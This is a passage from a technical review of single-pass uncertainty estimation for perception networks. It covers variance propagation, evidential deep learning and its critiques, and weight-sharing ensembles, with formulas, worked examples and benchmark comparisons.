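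The usual way to make a prediction is to draw a full set of weights at random, run the network, repeat this many times and average the outputs. The mean network needs less computation because it sets every weight to its mean and runs once, but it ignores the variances. Variance propagation also runs once, but it represents every number in the calculation by a mean and a variance. Each layer uses the means and variances it receives to compute those for the next layer.

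### Rules for each layer

A unit in a linear layer multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by weights $w_i$, adds up the results and adds an offset $b$. If all these quantities are independent, its output has

$$\mu_y=\sum_i\mu_{w_i}\mu_{x_i}+\mu_b,\qquad \sigma_y^2=\sum_i\Bigl[\sigma_{w_i}^2\mu_{x_i}^2+\bigl(\mu_{w_i}^2+\sigma_{w_i}^2\bigr)\sigma_{x_i}^2\Bigr]+\sigma_b^2$$

Suppose the weights have means of 1 and −0.5 and a variance of 0.01 each, with the inputs fixed at 2 and 1 and the offset at 0. The output mean is $1\times2-0.5\times1=1.5$, and the variance is $0.01\times2^2+0.01\times1^2=0.05$. If the inputs came from an earlier uncertain layer and had a variance of 0.1 each, they would add $1.01\times0.1+0.26\times0.1=0.127$ to the output variance, for a total of 0.177. Convolutional layers follow the same rule, since they apply one small linear layer at every position.

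Some implementations pass on each number's mean square, $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, instead of its variance. In the example with fixed inputs, the mean squares are 1.01 and 0.26 for the weights and 4 and 1 for the inputs. Their products add up to 4.30, and subtracting the squared means of the two products, 4 and 0.25, again leaves a variance of 0.05. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses this form in the Probabilistic Forward Pass, a method it credits to Roth. It keeps consecutive layers in the same representation to avoid conversions that add computation.

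Activation functions are harder because they bend. The simplest rule, linearisation, replaces the function $g$ with its tangent at the input mean:

$$\mu_y=g(\mu_x),\qquad \sigma_y^2=g'(\mu_x)^2\,\sigma_x^2$$

Linearisation works where the function is nearly straight over the range of likely inputs. The unit with mean 1.5 and variance 0.05 lies almost seven standard deviations above zero, so a ReLU leaves both numbers practically unchanged. Linearisation fails near the bend. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU sets the negative half of the distribution to zero and keeps the positive half, so the true output mean is 0.40, but linearisation gives 0. For an input with mean −1 and variance 1, linearisation gives an output mean and variance of zero, which removes all the uncertainty at that unit, even though the input is positive 16% of the time and the true output variance is 0.07.

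For a Gaussian input, the ReLU has exact formulas:

$$\mu_y=\mu_x\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right)+\sigma_x\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right),\qquad \sigma_y^2=\sigma_x^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right)+\mu_y(\mu_x-\mu_y)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below the given value. A ReLU never produces a negative number, so its output is no longer Gaussian, but the method approximates it as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance for the next layer. This is called moment matching.

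For a residual connection, which outputs $x+h(x)$, the usual rule adds the means and the variances of the input and the branch $h$:

$$\mu_y=\mu_x+\mu_h,\qquad \sigma_y^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_h^2$$

Adding the variances of a residual block's input and branch output treats the two as independent. If the branch outputs $-0.5x$, the block halves its input and the true variance is $0.25\sigma_x^2$. If it outputs $0.5x$, the true variance is $2.25\sigma_x^2$. The rule gives $1.25\sigma_x^2$ in both cases. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, single out this assumption as potentially harmful.

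The linear rule also assumes that a layer's inputs are independent, which is rarely true because they are computed from the same values in the layer before. Suppose two units always output the same uncertain value, with variance 1. A later unit that subtracts one from the other always outputs zero, but the rule gives it a variance of 2. If the later unit adds them instead, the true variance is 4, but the rule again gives 2.

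Tracking the covariances between units would correct this, but *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade et al., 2026) estimates that storing them would take between 1,000 and 100,000 times the memory of a transformer's ordinary activations. Methods for large networks therefore keep only the variances, which leaves the error uncorrected.

### Dropout noise without repeated passes

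In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the output of MC dropout on driving scenes in a single pass. A dropout layer with rate $p$ multiplies each activation by 0 with probability $p$ and by 1 otherwise, so its output for a fixed activation $a$ has mean $(1-p)a$ and variance $p(1-p)a^2$. For an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.3, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 0.84. The method then propagates this variance through the later layers to the output.

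Their main test used Bayesian SegNet, a segmentation network with dropout in its central blocks, on the CamVid street scenes. The propagated uncertainty was high in much the same places as the uncertainty from MC dropout with 50 passes, mainly along the edges of objects. When they sorted the pixels by uncertainty, the error rate rose similarly for both methods. But the propagated values were far too small. The average gap between the two variances was 93.7% of the average variance from MC dropout, which suggests that the propagated values averaged about a sixteenth of the sampled ones.

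Postels and colleagues attribute this to the missing covariances and the distance between the last dropout layer and the output. The loss can build up quickly. Suppose a layer averages nine neighbouring activations that all contain the same error, with variance 1. The average contains that error too, so its variance is still 1. Under the independence rule, the errors would partly cancel, giving a variance of 1/9. After three such layers, the rule gives about 0.001, while the true variance is still 1.

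An uncertainty estimate that is too small by the same factor everywhere still ranks errors correctly, and multiplying it by one constant fixes the scale. But a warning threshold taken from MC dropout would trigger hardly any warnings if applied to these uncorrected values.

The approximation was better when the dropout layer was close to the output. Postels and colleagues found it exact in a toy regression problem with dropout just before the last hidden layer. They also trained a SegNet without pedestrians and cyclists, using dropout only before the final classifier. Compared with a network trained on all classes, average uncertainty rose proportionally most for those two classes. This is encouraging for detecting unfamiliar road users, but the researchers give no detection score for this test and compare the result with MC dropout only in example images.

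In *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks*, Brach, Sick and Dürr (2023) propagate both the mean and the variance, whereas Postels and colleagues propagated only the variance. They also add a rule for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. They use exact formulas for the mean and variance of the maximum of two independent Gaussians, but know of none for more than two. For a window of four values, they therefore treat the maximum of the first two as Gaussian, then repeat the step with the third value and again with the fourth. The method works on any network trained with standard dropout, without retraining.

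Brach and colleagues trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested whether its uncertainty separated those classes from the other five. One propagated pass did about as well as 20 passes of MC dropout, and MC dropout did slightly better at about 30. In a separate test on all ten classes, accuracy was 71.7% for the ordinary network, 74.7% for MC dropout and 74.6% for the single-pass method. The network had only three convolutional layers, so the covariance errors had few layers in which to accumulate.

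### Linearising a vision transformer

Li and colleagues extended variance propagation to much larger networks, including the Vision Transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each patch with a weighted average of values computed from all the patches. The network calculates the averaging weights with a softmax over products of two uncertain quantities, which would make the Gaussian approximation inaccurate. Li and colleagues therefore compute the averaging weights from the means of those quantities and treat them as fixed. Only the values then carry variance, so the method ignores uncertainty about which patches are relevant to one another.

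One sampling-free method linearises the activation functions and fits a single scaling factor for the output variance on held-out images. On CIFAR-100, with variational weights in the attention layers, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.023, compared with 0.047 for 50 random draws of the weights. The scaling factor may explain much of that advantage, since the paper describes fitting it only for the sampling-free method.

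On an H100, a data-centre graphics card, an ordinary pass of the ViT took 3.74 ms per image and the propagated pass took 4.35 ms, only 16% more. Sampling took about 200 ms. However, only layers in the last two of the ViT's 12 transformer blocks had uncertain weights, so the first ten could run as usual. On a small fully connected network, propagation took 0.54 ms, nearly eight times as long as an ordinary pass (0.07 ms).

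Li and colleagues ran only limited tests on unfamiliar data. A ViT trained on CIFAR-10 generally had higher entropy on photographs of house numbers than on familiar images, and a small network trained on clothing pictures showed a similar separation on handwritten digits. They plot the two entropy distributions but report no AUROC to compare with SNGP or DDU. They also note that the ViT was slightly underconfident on familiar images.

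A less obvious drawback of linearisation is that the variance never influences the mean. Each layer sets its output mean to $g(\mu_x)$, exactly as the mean network would, so the variances matter only when the final step turns the logits into probabilities. Wieczorek and colleagues found that this left the method's error ranking no better than the mean network's in most of their tests, even when they made the weights uncertain throughout the network.

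Li and colleagues found that linearisation outperformed exact moment matching on handwritten digits, with an accuracy of 97.6% against 94.9% and an ECE of 0.027 against 0.498. Wieczorek and colleagues got better error ranking from moment matching, using larger networks and variances learned during training. The two results need not conflict, because a formula that is exact for one activation still depends on the variance it receives. If earlier layers have overestimated that variance, moment matching also shifts the mean by too much, whereas linearisation computes the mean without using the variance.

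### Correcting the variance at every layer

Wieczorek and colleagues' Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP) uses exact or closely approximated moments for the activation functions, a new rule for normalisation layers and a correction to the variance at several points in the network.

Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, takes the $D$ numbers in a list, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and offset. The division causes the difficulty, because the standard deviation depends on inputs that are themselves uncertain. Li and colleagues calculate the spread $s^2$ from the input means alone. CVP uses its expected value:

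$$s^2_{\text{expected}}=s^2_{\text{means}}+\frac{D-1}{D}\,\bar v$$

Here $s^2_{\text{means}}$ is the spread of the input means and $\bar v$ is the average variance of the inputs. The correction accounts for the fact that uncertain inputs are, on average, more spread out than their means. Once the expected spread replaces the actual one, the layer only shifts and rescales its input, so the linear rule applies.

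Suppose the means of 768 numbers have a spread of 1 and each number has a variance of 0.5. The simpler rule divides by 1, but CVP divides by $\sqrt{1+0.499}\approx1.22$, which makes the output means 18% smaller and the output variance a third lower. In tests on artificial inputs, Wieczorek and colleagues found that the simpler rule drifted further from the result of 4,000 random samples as the input variance grew, while their own rule, CVP, stayed close.

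Batch normalisation is less of a problem in a trained network because it normally uses a fixed mean and variance stored during training. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) therefore handles it with the same kind of rule as a linear layer.

The rules still ignore covariances, so their errors build up with depth. CVP multiplies the variance by a learned factor before activation and normalisation layers, where the variance also affects the mean. Wieczorek and colleagues fit these factors by freezing the network's weights and minimising the log score on held-out images. This resembles temperature scaling, but it uses many factors throughout the network instead of one at the output, so it can change which predictions rank as the most uncertain.

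The method depends heavily on this correction. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Averaged over six benchmarks, AURC was 6.20% for the full method and 6.48% with only one factor, at the output. The mean network, which ignores the variances, scored 6.39%, so without the layer-by-layer factors the new rules made error ranking worse. The learned factors at the logits exceeded 100 for one network and fell below 0.1 for another, so the uncorrected variances can be far from useful values.

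The results for image classification are below. Times are relative to one pass with randomly drawn weights, and coverage is the share of images the system can accept while keeping the error rate at or below 1%.

| Network and method | Time | Accuracy | AURC | Coverage at 1% error | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **ResNet-50, ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Mean network | 1.0 | 77.2% | 6.26 | 23.7% | 0.035 |
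| Mean network, temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 6.28 | 23.5% | 0.013 |
| Four random draws | 4.0 | 76.9% | 6.49 | 23.0% | 0.016 |
| Linearisation | 2.6 | 77.2% | 6.28 | 23.3% | 0.014 |
| CVP | 2.9 | 77.5% | 6.18 | 23.8% | 0.014 |
| **ViT-Base, CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Mean network | 0.9 | 87.2% | 2.42 | 52.8% | 0.046 |
| Mean network, temperature scaling | 0.9 | 87.2% | 2.46 | 51.9% | 0.028 |
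| Four random draws | 4.0 | 87.5% | 2.32 | 56.0% | 0.020 |
| Linearisation | 2.3 | 87.2% | 2.48 | 51.3% | 0.030 |
| CVP | 2.6 | 88.1% | 2.16 | 56.9% | 0.019 |

On ImageNet, the gain is hard to justify for a vehicle, because AURC fell only about 1%, from 6.26 to 6.18, while running time nearly tripled. Temperature scaling calibrated the network just as well without adding running time, and the difference in coverage is within the variation between training runs. The ViT benefited much more on CIFAR-100, where AURC fell about 11%, from 2.42 to 2.16, and the system could accept four more images in every hundred at the same error limit. On both datasets, CVP ranked errors better than four random draws did, and took less time.

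### The price of a single pass

A single pass that carries means and variances takes considerably longer than an ordinary pass. On A100 data-centre graphics cards, with code compiled for speed, CVP took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one random draw across the six benchmarks. For the ViT, the mean network took 0.9 times as long as one random draw, so CVP took nearly three times as long as an ordinary pass. At the ResNet-50 ratio, a network that normally needs 12 ms per frame would need about 35 ms, slightly more than the 33.3 ms between frames at 30 Hz.

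Memory roughly doubles because each weight and each activation needs a variance. The 85.9 million weights of ViT-Base take about 344 MB at four bytes each, and their variances take the same amount again. The computer also has to read these variances for every frame, which may matter more than storage on a small board with slow memory.

Tracking the full covariance can require even more computation. Postels and colleagues tested it on a small network that predicts house prices and found it faster than MC dropout only when MC dropout used more than about 175 passes. It estimated the spread more accurately than MC dropout did even with 500 passes, but running that many is impractical in a moving vehicle.

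CVP's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is unknown. Its six benchmarks use test data of the same kind as the training data, and the appendix adds no tests under distribution shift. Wieczorek and colleagues leave out-of-distribution detection to future work. They fit the correction factors on familiar images, so the factors may no longer compensate for the missing covariances if an unusual scene changes how strongly activations vary together.

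The method also needs suitable weight variances. Wieczorek and colleagues tested only networks trained with IVON, an optimiser that learns a variance for each weight with about as much computation as ordinary training. They say using variances from a Laplace approximation would take further engineering, so an engineer can't simply add CVP to an ordinary trained network.

Other recent work improves the propagation formulas. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) trained a Bayesian network by random sampling and then compared ways of propagating uncertainty through its activation functions. Exact moment matching came closest to the sampled answer, but it was still not exact, because the product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain input is not Gaussian. Training by sampling made the comparison fair, because a network trained with a faulty propagation formula can learn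 weight variances that compensate for the fault and so predict well anyway.

*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) drops the Gaussian assumption and derives the exact output distribution of a Bayesian ReLU layer. It reports the best calibration among the methods tested on CIFAR-100. The method also accurately estimates the probability of extreme values in regression problems where other methods understate it, which could be useful for rare but very large errors in estimated distance.

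### Keeping only the last layer uncertain

Most of the extra cost disappears if only the last layer has uncertain weights. The hidden layers run once with ordinary numbers and produce the features $h(x)$. If the last layer's weights are independent, the variance of the logit for class $k$ is

$$\mathrm{var}_k(x)=\sum_i h_i(x)^2\,\sigma_{ik}^2$$

With 640 features and 19 classes, an uncertain last layer needs only 12,160 stored variances. Image classification uses the formula once per image and segmentation uses it once per pixel, but in both cases it adds little computation compared with the hidden layers. Li and colleagues measured 3.78 ms per image for a ViT with an uncertain last layer and 3.73 ms for the ordinary network. Because the features have no variance, the approximations that cause problems in deep networks are hardly needed.

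Sampling also takes little compute here, as with SNGP's random draws. Variance propagation therefore saves the most time when many layers are uncertain, which is also when its approximations are least accurate.

The variance in the formula above grows with the size of the features rather than with their distance from the training data. If an unfamiliar object produces features half as large as a pedestrian's but otherwise identical, its logit variance is only a quarter of the pedestrian's. SNGP, a last-layer model of this kind, largely avoids this problem by placing random cosine features, which have roughly the same overall size for every input, before the uncertain weights.

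Li and colleagues compared an uncertain last layer with uncertain attention layers in the last two blocks of the ViT. On CIFAR-10 the ECE was 0.007 for both. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.041 for the last layer and 0.017 for the attention layers. They attribute the lower ECE to making more layers uncertain, but they retrained only the uncertain layers, so the last-layer network had less freedom to adapt to the new dataset. Its accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 87.9% for the attention-layer network. Some of the difference in calibration may also come from this more limited retraining.

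A last-layer model, like the other methods that rely on one trained network's features, cannot represent uncertainty about the features themselves, so it still confuses a deer with pedestrians when feature collapse gives them similar features. Making the last two blocks uncertain, as Li and colleagues did, lets the model represent some alternative features, but this does not help if the first ten blocks have already discarded the details that distinguish the deer, such as its antlers.

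## Can a network state its own uncertainty without a teacher?

A distilled student learns its Dirichlet distribution, which describes how class probabilities might vary, from the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Evidential learning uses ordinary class labels to train a network to output the same kind of distribution, so it needs no ensemble. The best-known version, from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018), runs an ordinary network once per image and replaces only the softmax, so it adds almost no computation.

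### From network outputs to evidence

The last layer produces one number per class, and a ReLU or a similar function makes sure that none is negative. The result $e_k$ is called the evidence for class $k$. With $K$ classes, the Dirichlet parameters, class probabilities and uncertainty are

$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and signpost. Evidence of (27, 0, 0) gives parameters of (28, 1, 1) and a total $S$ of 30, so the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.93 and the uncertainty $u$ is 0.1. With no evidence, every probability is 1/3 and $u$ is 1. Evidence of (13.5, 13.5, 0) splits the probability almost evenly between pedestrian and cyclist, but $u$ is still 0.1. The output can therefore distinguish an object that resembles two known classes from one that resembles none, which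 a softmax cannot do.

A statistician who started with no preference between the three classes and then saw 27 pedestrians in a row would arrive at the same distribution, with parameters (28, 1, 1). An evidential network outputs 27 because of how training adjusted its weights, not because it counted 27 observations, so the meaning of that number depends on the training loss.

### The loss and its regulariser

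Sensoy and colleagues average the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k (y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$$

The first sum penalises wrong probabilities and the second penalises a wide distribution. Two other losses, based on the log score, produced excessive evidence and trained less stably.

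A regulariser then penalises evidence for the wrong classes. It resets the correct class's parameter to 1, leaves the others as they are, and measures the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are all 1. The weight of this penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs. A full-strength penalty from the start, when the network still misclassifies many images, could push all the evidence to zero before the network had learned anything.

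With evidence of (27, 0, 0), the loss is 0.011 if the object is a pedestrian, and the regulariser adds nothing. If the object is a cyclist, the loss is 1.81 and the regulariser at full weight adds 4.11. With no evidence for any class, the loss is 0.83 whatever the label. The network therefore gets the lowest loss on training images it cannot classify by outputting little evidence.

Sensoy and colleagues tested this on small image-classification networks. When they gradually rotated a handwritten 1, an ordinary softmax network confidently labelled it 2 and then 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five. The evidential network was much less confident on the unfamiliar classes than the softmax network, MC dropout or a deep ensemble. Its accuracy on the familiar classes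 was 83%, compared with 76% for the softmax network and 79% for the ensemble. These results are promising, but the comparison plots each method's uncertainty only on unfamiliar images, with no AUROC to show how well it separates them from familiar ones.

### Labels do not show how uncertain a network should be

A network can learn class probabilities from labels alone. If 60 of 100 similar blurred shapes are pedestrians, a suitable loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.6. But no label specifies how uncertain the network should be about that 0.6. This uncertainty should be large after ten examples and small after ten thousand. The lack of such a label is the central objection to evidential learning, and *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sets it out formally.

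They first consider the loss without its regulariser, and prove that for the usual losses the best distribution always puts all its mass on a single point, however few examples there are. With the squared-error loss, for example, if the class probabilities stay at 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03 while $S$ rises from 30 to 300, the second sum falls from 0.0041 to 0.0004 and the first doesn't change. More evidence therefore always lowers the loss, whatever the size of the training set.

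A regulariser prevents this, but its weight affects how much uncertainty the network reports. Bengs and colleagues simulated a learner that estimates how often a fair coin lands heads, using squared error and a penalty for departing from a flat distribution. The table gives the entropy of the learner's distribution, where 0 means complete certainty and 9.97 means complete ignorance.

| Regulariser weight | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
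|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

After ten tosses, the learner can be completely certain or almost completely ignorant, depending on the weight the designer chose. When the weight is above zero, uncertainty falls with more data, but the values depend almost entirely on the weight divided by the number of tosses. For example, a weight of 0.1 with 1,000 tosses and a weight of 10 with 100,000 both give 4.87. A penalty applied once to the whole sample would produce this pattern. Evidential networks instead apply the penalty to every training image, so it grows with the dataset and, as Bengs and colleagues point out, its influence never fades.

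A stronger result comes from Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They found an error in the proofs of two of the three theorems by Bengs and colleagues, and one of those theorems fails once the error is corrected. Their own theorem calculates the distribution that training aims for. If the loss averages the log score over the Dirichlet and adds $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from a flat Dirichlet, the ideal parameters are

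$$\alpha_k=1+\frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for that image. These probabilities add up to one, so the total is always $K+1/\lambda$. With three classes, a regulariser weight of 0.1 gives a total of 13 and an uncertainty of 0.23, while a weight of 0.01 gives 103 and 0.03. The number of training images does not appear in the formula. In effect, the loss treats each label as $1/\lambda$ observations, then averages over similar images where a statistician would add them up.

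The theorem also covers squared error, although the ideal distribution then has no simple formula. But Shen, Ryu and colleagues assume a penalty on the evidence for every class, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempt the correct class. With that exemption, an image whose label is never in doubt has no ideal amount of evidence, because more evidence is always better.

Experiments on real images agreed with the theorem. As the training set grew, the networks became more accurate, but their average epistemic uncertainty on test images hardly changed. Their aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the images, varied with the regulariser weight.

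Another way to judge a network's uncertainty estimates is to compare them with how much its predictions would vary if it had trained on a different sample of the same size. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) measured this variation by training 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples of an artificial two-class problem with a single input. They then compared the spread of those networks' predictions with the distributions from evidential networks. Without a regulariser, one evidential loss gave almost no spread. Adding a regulariser widened the spread, but it still differed substantially from that of the ordinary networks, especially where there were no training data. None of the regulariser weights they tried between 0 and 0.5 produced a close match.

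They also explain that minimising the loss with the regulariser is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while holding the total uncertainty over the training images fixed. The regulariser's weight sets this "uncertainty budget", and training only divides it among the images.

The evidential loss that averages the class probabilities before scoring them can be the same for different uncertainties. For example, parameters of (28, 1, 1) and (280, 10, 10) have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.01, but they give the same average probabilities and therefore the same loss. When Jürgens and colleagues trained networks with this loss 40 times on the same data, the evidence varied widely between runs.

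Jürgens and colleagues accept that their reference isn't a ground truth, and one could object that it is a choice, because epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare against. The theorem about training-set size is harder to dismiss, since epistemic uncertainty is by definition the part of uncertainty that more data should reduce.

### The score can still be useful

Ranking errors and detecting unfamiliar objects depend only on relative uncertainty, so $u$ can be useful even if its absolute values mean little. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential networks often do well in out-of-distribution detection.

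Shen, Ryu and colleagues likewise accept that the networks can detect unfamiliar input efficiently. On CIFAR-10, detection improved as they reduced the regulariser weight from 0.1 to 0.0001. At the lowest weight, the ideal total for ten classes is 10,010, so the stated uncertainty on familiar images is close to zero. The best setting for detection therefore made the absolute uncertainty values least informative. An engineer would also have to choose a new threshold after any change to the weight.

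An evidential network may fail to detect unfamiliar images, because the basic loss sets a target for evidence only on the training images. In a test with artificial two-dimensional points, one evidential method could not tell the region containing data from the empty space around it. Some variants address this by adding unfamiliar images to the training set, with the flat distribution as their target. Others reduce the evidence where estimated feature density is low, much as DDU uses density to detect unfamiliar images. Both approaches helped on the artificial points, but neither had a clear advantage on real images.

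Shen, Ryu and colleagues recommend using a teacher. They trained 100 networks on different random subsets of the data, then distilled their predictions into one network with a Dirichlet output. The student's epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should, and the student was among the best methods at out-of-distribution detection and error ranking.

### Limiting the evidence for every class

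Newer formulations mostly try to stop evidence from growing too large. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, VI-EDL, in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*. They argue that the original regulariser does not limit evidence for the correct class, and that the network then also produces large outputs for unfamiliar images.

The first extends the penalty to every class, a change derived from variational inference, which approximates probability distributions that are too hard to compute exactly. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and three classes, evidence of 27 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.42, while evidence of 6 gives 0.28. Training therefore lowers the evidence even on clear, correctly classified images. At an evidence of 6, the class probability is only 0.78 and the uncertainty is 0.33, so the probabilities may well be underconfident.

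The second change replaces the last linear layer. VI-EDL learns one prototype vector $r_k$ per class and computes

$$e_k=\mathrm{softplus}\bigl(\gamma\,(\cos(h(x),r_k)-m)\bigr)$$

where softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU and training also sets the scale $\gamma$ and margin $m$. The cosine depends on the direction of the features but not on their length. In a linear layer, features twice as long produce outputs about twice as large, so an unusually strong response to rain or sensor noise can look like strong evidence. The cosine removes that effect and puts an upper limit on the evidence. An unfamiliar object whose features point in the same direction as a pedestrian's still gets high evidence, so feature collapse remains a problem.

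Neither change answers the theoretical objection. The loss has the form that Shen, Ryu and colleagues analysed, so its ideal evidence still depends on the penalty weight rather than the amount of data. Tang and colleagues also offer a proof that adding 1 to the evidence is best, but they show only that an upper bound on the error rises with the added constant, and they allow no constant below 1.

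The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and three other datasets supplied the unfamiliar images. The comparison includes two other recent variants. Re-EDL makes the added constant adjustable and simplifies the loss, and F-EDL uses a more flexible distribution than the Dirichlet. The last three columns give the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Flowers | CIFAR-100 |
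|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax baseline | 82.9% | 0.838 | 0.809 | 0.727 |
| Ensemble of five | 91.1% | 0.873 | 0.841 | 0.843 |
| Original evidential network | 82.0% | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| Re-EDL | 90.1% | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| F-EDL | 89.3% | 0.822 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| VI-EDL | 92.3% | 0.936 | 0.879 | 0.876 |

VI-EDL has the highest score in every column, but its lead over Re-EDL on CIFAR-100 is tiny. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, VI-EDL wrongly accepted 66% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 58% for Re-EDL and 60% for the ensemble. The baselines also look weak. The plain softmax network in Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, higher than VI-EDL's 0.936 here. The networks differ, so this doesn't show that softmax is better, but it casts doubt on the size of the improvement.

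An evidential network can even assign more evidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Tang and colleagues trained the original evidential network on microscope images of blood cells and tested it on scans of organs. Its AUROC was 0.153, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so it usually assigned more evidence to the scans. The softmax baseline also did worse than chance, at 0.304, and the ensemble was near chance at 0.513. VI-EDL reached 0.775.

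The test closest to driving used BDD100K, a large collection of road scenes. Tang and colleagues added artificial rain to 500 clear images and artificial fog to another 500. Average uncertainty rose by 41% for VI-EDL (from 0.413 on normal images to 0.581 on the altered ones), 26% for F-EDL (0.250 to 0.315) and 13% for Re-EDL (0.233 to 0.263). VI-EDL therefore responded most strongly to the weather, but averages do not show how much the uncertainties for normal and altered images overlap, and Tang and colleagues give no AUROC for this test. They also do not report whether uncertainty was higher on the images that the network got wrong, as it would need to be for a vehicle to keep using its camera in light rain.

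## Can an ensemble share one pass, or spread its cost over time?

Evidential outputs, distilled students and propagated variances are all meant to approximate the disagreement within an ensemble without running several networks. A compromise is to make several predictions for each image but share most of the weights or computation among them. Sharing computation saves time, but some methods that run in "one pass" share only the weights, which saves memory.

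### Sharing the weights

The simplest design shares every layer except the last. The sub-ensemble in the *probly* library computes the features once and passes them to ten separate linear output layers, or heads. This adds very little time, but every head receives the same features, so feature collapse affects all ten. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reports that three such heads made nearly identical predictions on all test images. TreeNet, an older design in the same comparison, separates the members earlier by giving each its own final group of residual blocks. Its members differed more, but it took about 50% longer than a single network.

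BatchEnsemble, from Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gives each member its own version of every layer at little cost in memory. All members share a weight matrix $W$, and member $m$ adds two short vectors, $r_m$ for the layer's inputs and $s_m$ for its outputs:

$$W_m = W\circ r_m s_m^\top$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds 1,024 numbers. For a ResNet-32 with four members, Wen and colleagues report about 10% more parameters, while four separate networks need 300% more.

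To run the members together, the computer copies the image once per member and processes the copies as a batch. The copies differ once the first layer has scaled them, so four members still need about four times the multiplications of one network. Wen and colleagues report a threefold speed-up for BatchEnsemble over four separate networks, but this depends on hardware with room for larger batches. On one core of a TPU, Google's AI accelerator, Havasi and colleagues measured 2.55 ms per image for BatchEnsemble, 2.54 ms for four separate networks and 0.63 ms for one. An embedded processor already busy with perception is unlikely to have much idle capacity, so it is safer to assume that BatchEnsemble will take about as long as four separate networks.

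*Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) duplicates even less, giving each member its own normalisation layers and sharing all the convolutions. In a ResNet-32, parameters other than ordinary weights and biases make up about 1% of the total. To turn one trained network into an ensemble, an engineer can freeze its weights, then reset and retrain the normalisation layers for each member in turn.

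Ahmed and colleagues describe two ways to run the ensemble. On chips that cannot process batches, a counter selects a different set of normalisation layers for each pass, so five members take five passes. On other chips the members run as a batch, and Ahmed and colleagues say this takes no longer than running a single network because the method needs no additional computation. But the members' activations differ after the first normalisation layer, so every later convolution has to process five inputs instead of one. The latency can match a single network's only if a single network would leave part of the chip idle. Ahmed and colleagues report relative resource use without naming a board on which they measured it.

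On CamVid road scenes, five members segmented about as well as one network, with an mIoU of 63.99% against 63.95%. The evidence on uncertainty is mixed. On CIFAR-10, entropy rose by a larger ratio from familiar to unfamiliar images than it did with a deep ensemble, but that ratio can be large because entropy on familiar images is small. The deep ensemble had the better log score on all ten regression datasets. Ahmed and colleagues attribute their weaker scores to tuning for squared error.

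### Dividing one network among the members

MIMO (multi-input, multi-output), from Havasi and colleagues, shares the computation across the ensemble. Its first layer takes three images at once and its last layer makes three predictions. During training, the three images are unrelated and each output must label its own image. Features from the other two images don't help, so the network divides into three largely separate subnetworks. In use, all three inputs receive the same camera image and the outputs form an ensemble. The extra input and output weights add 0.03% to the parameters and 0.01% to the arithmetic.

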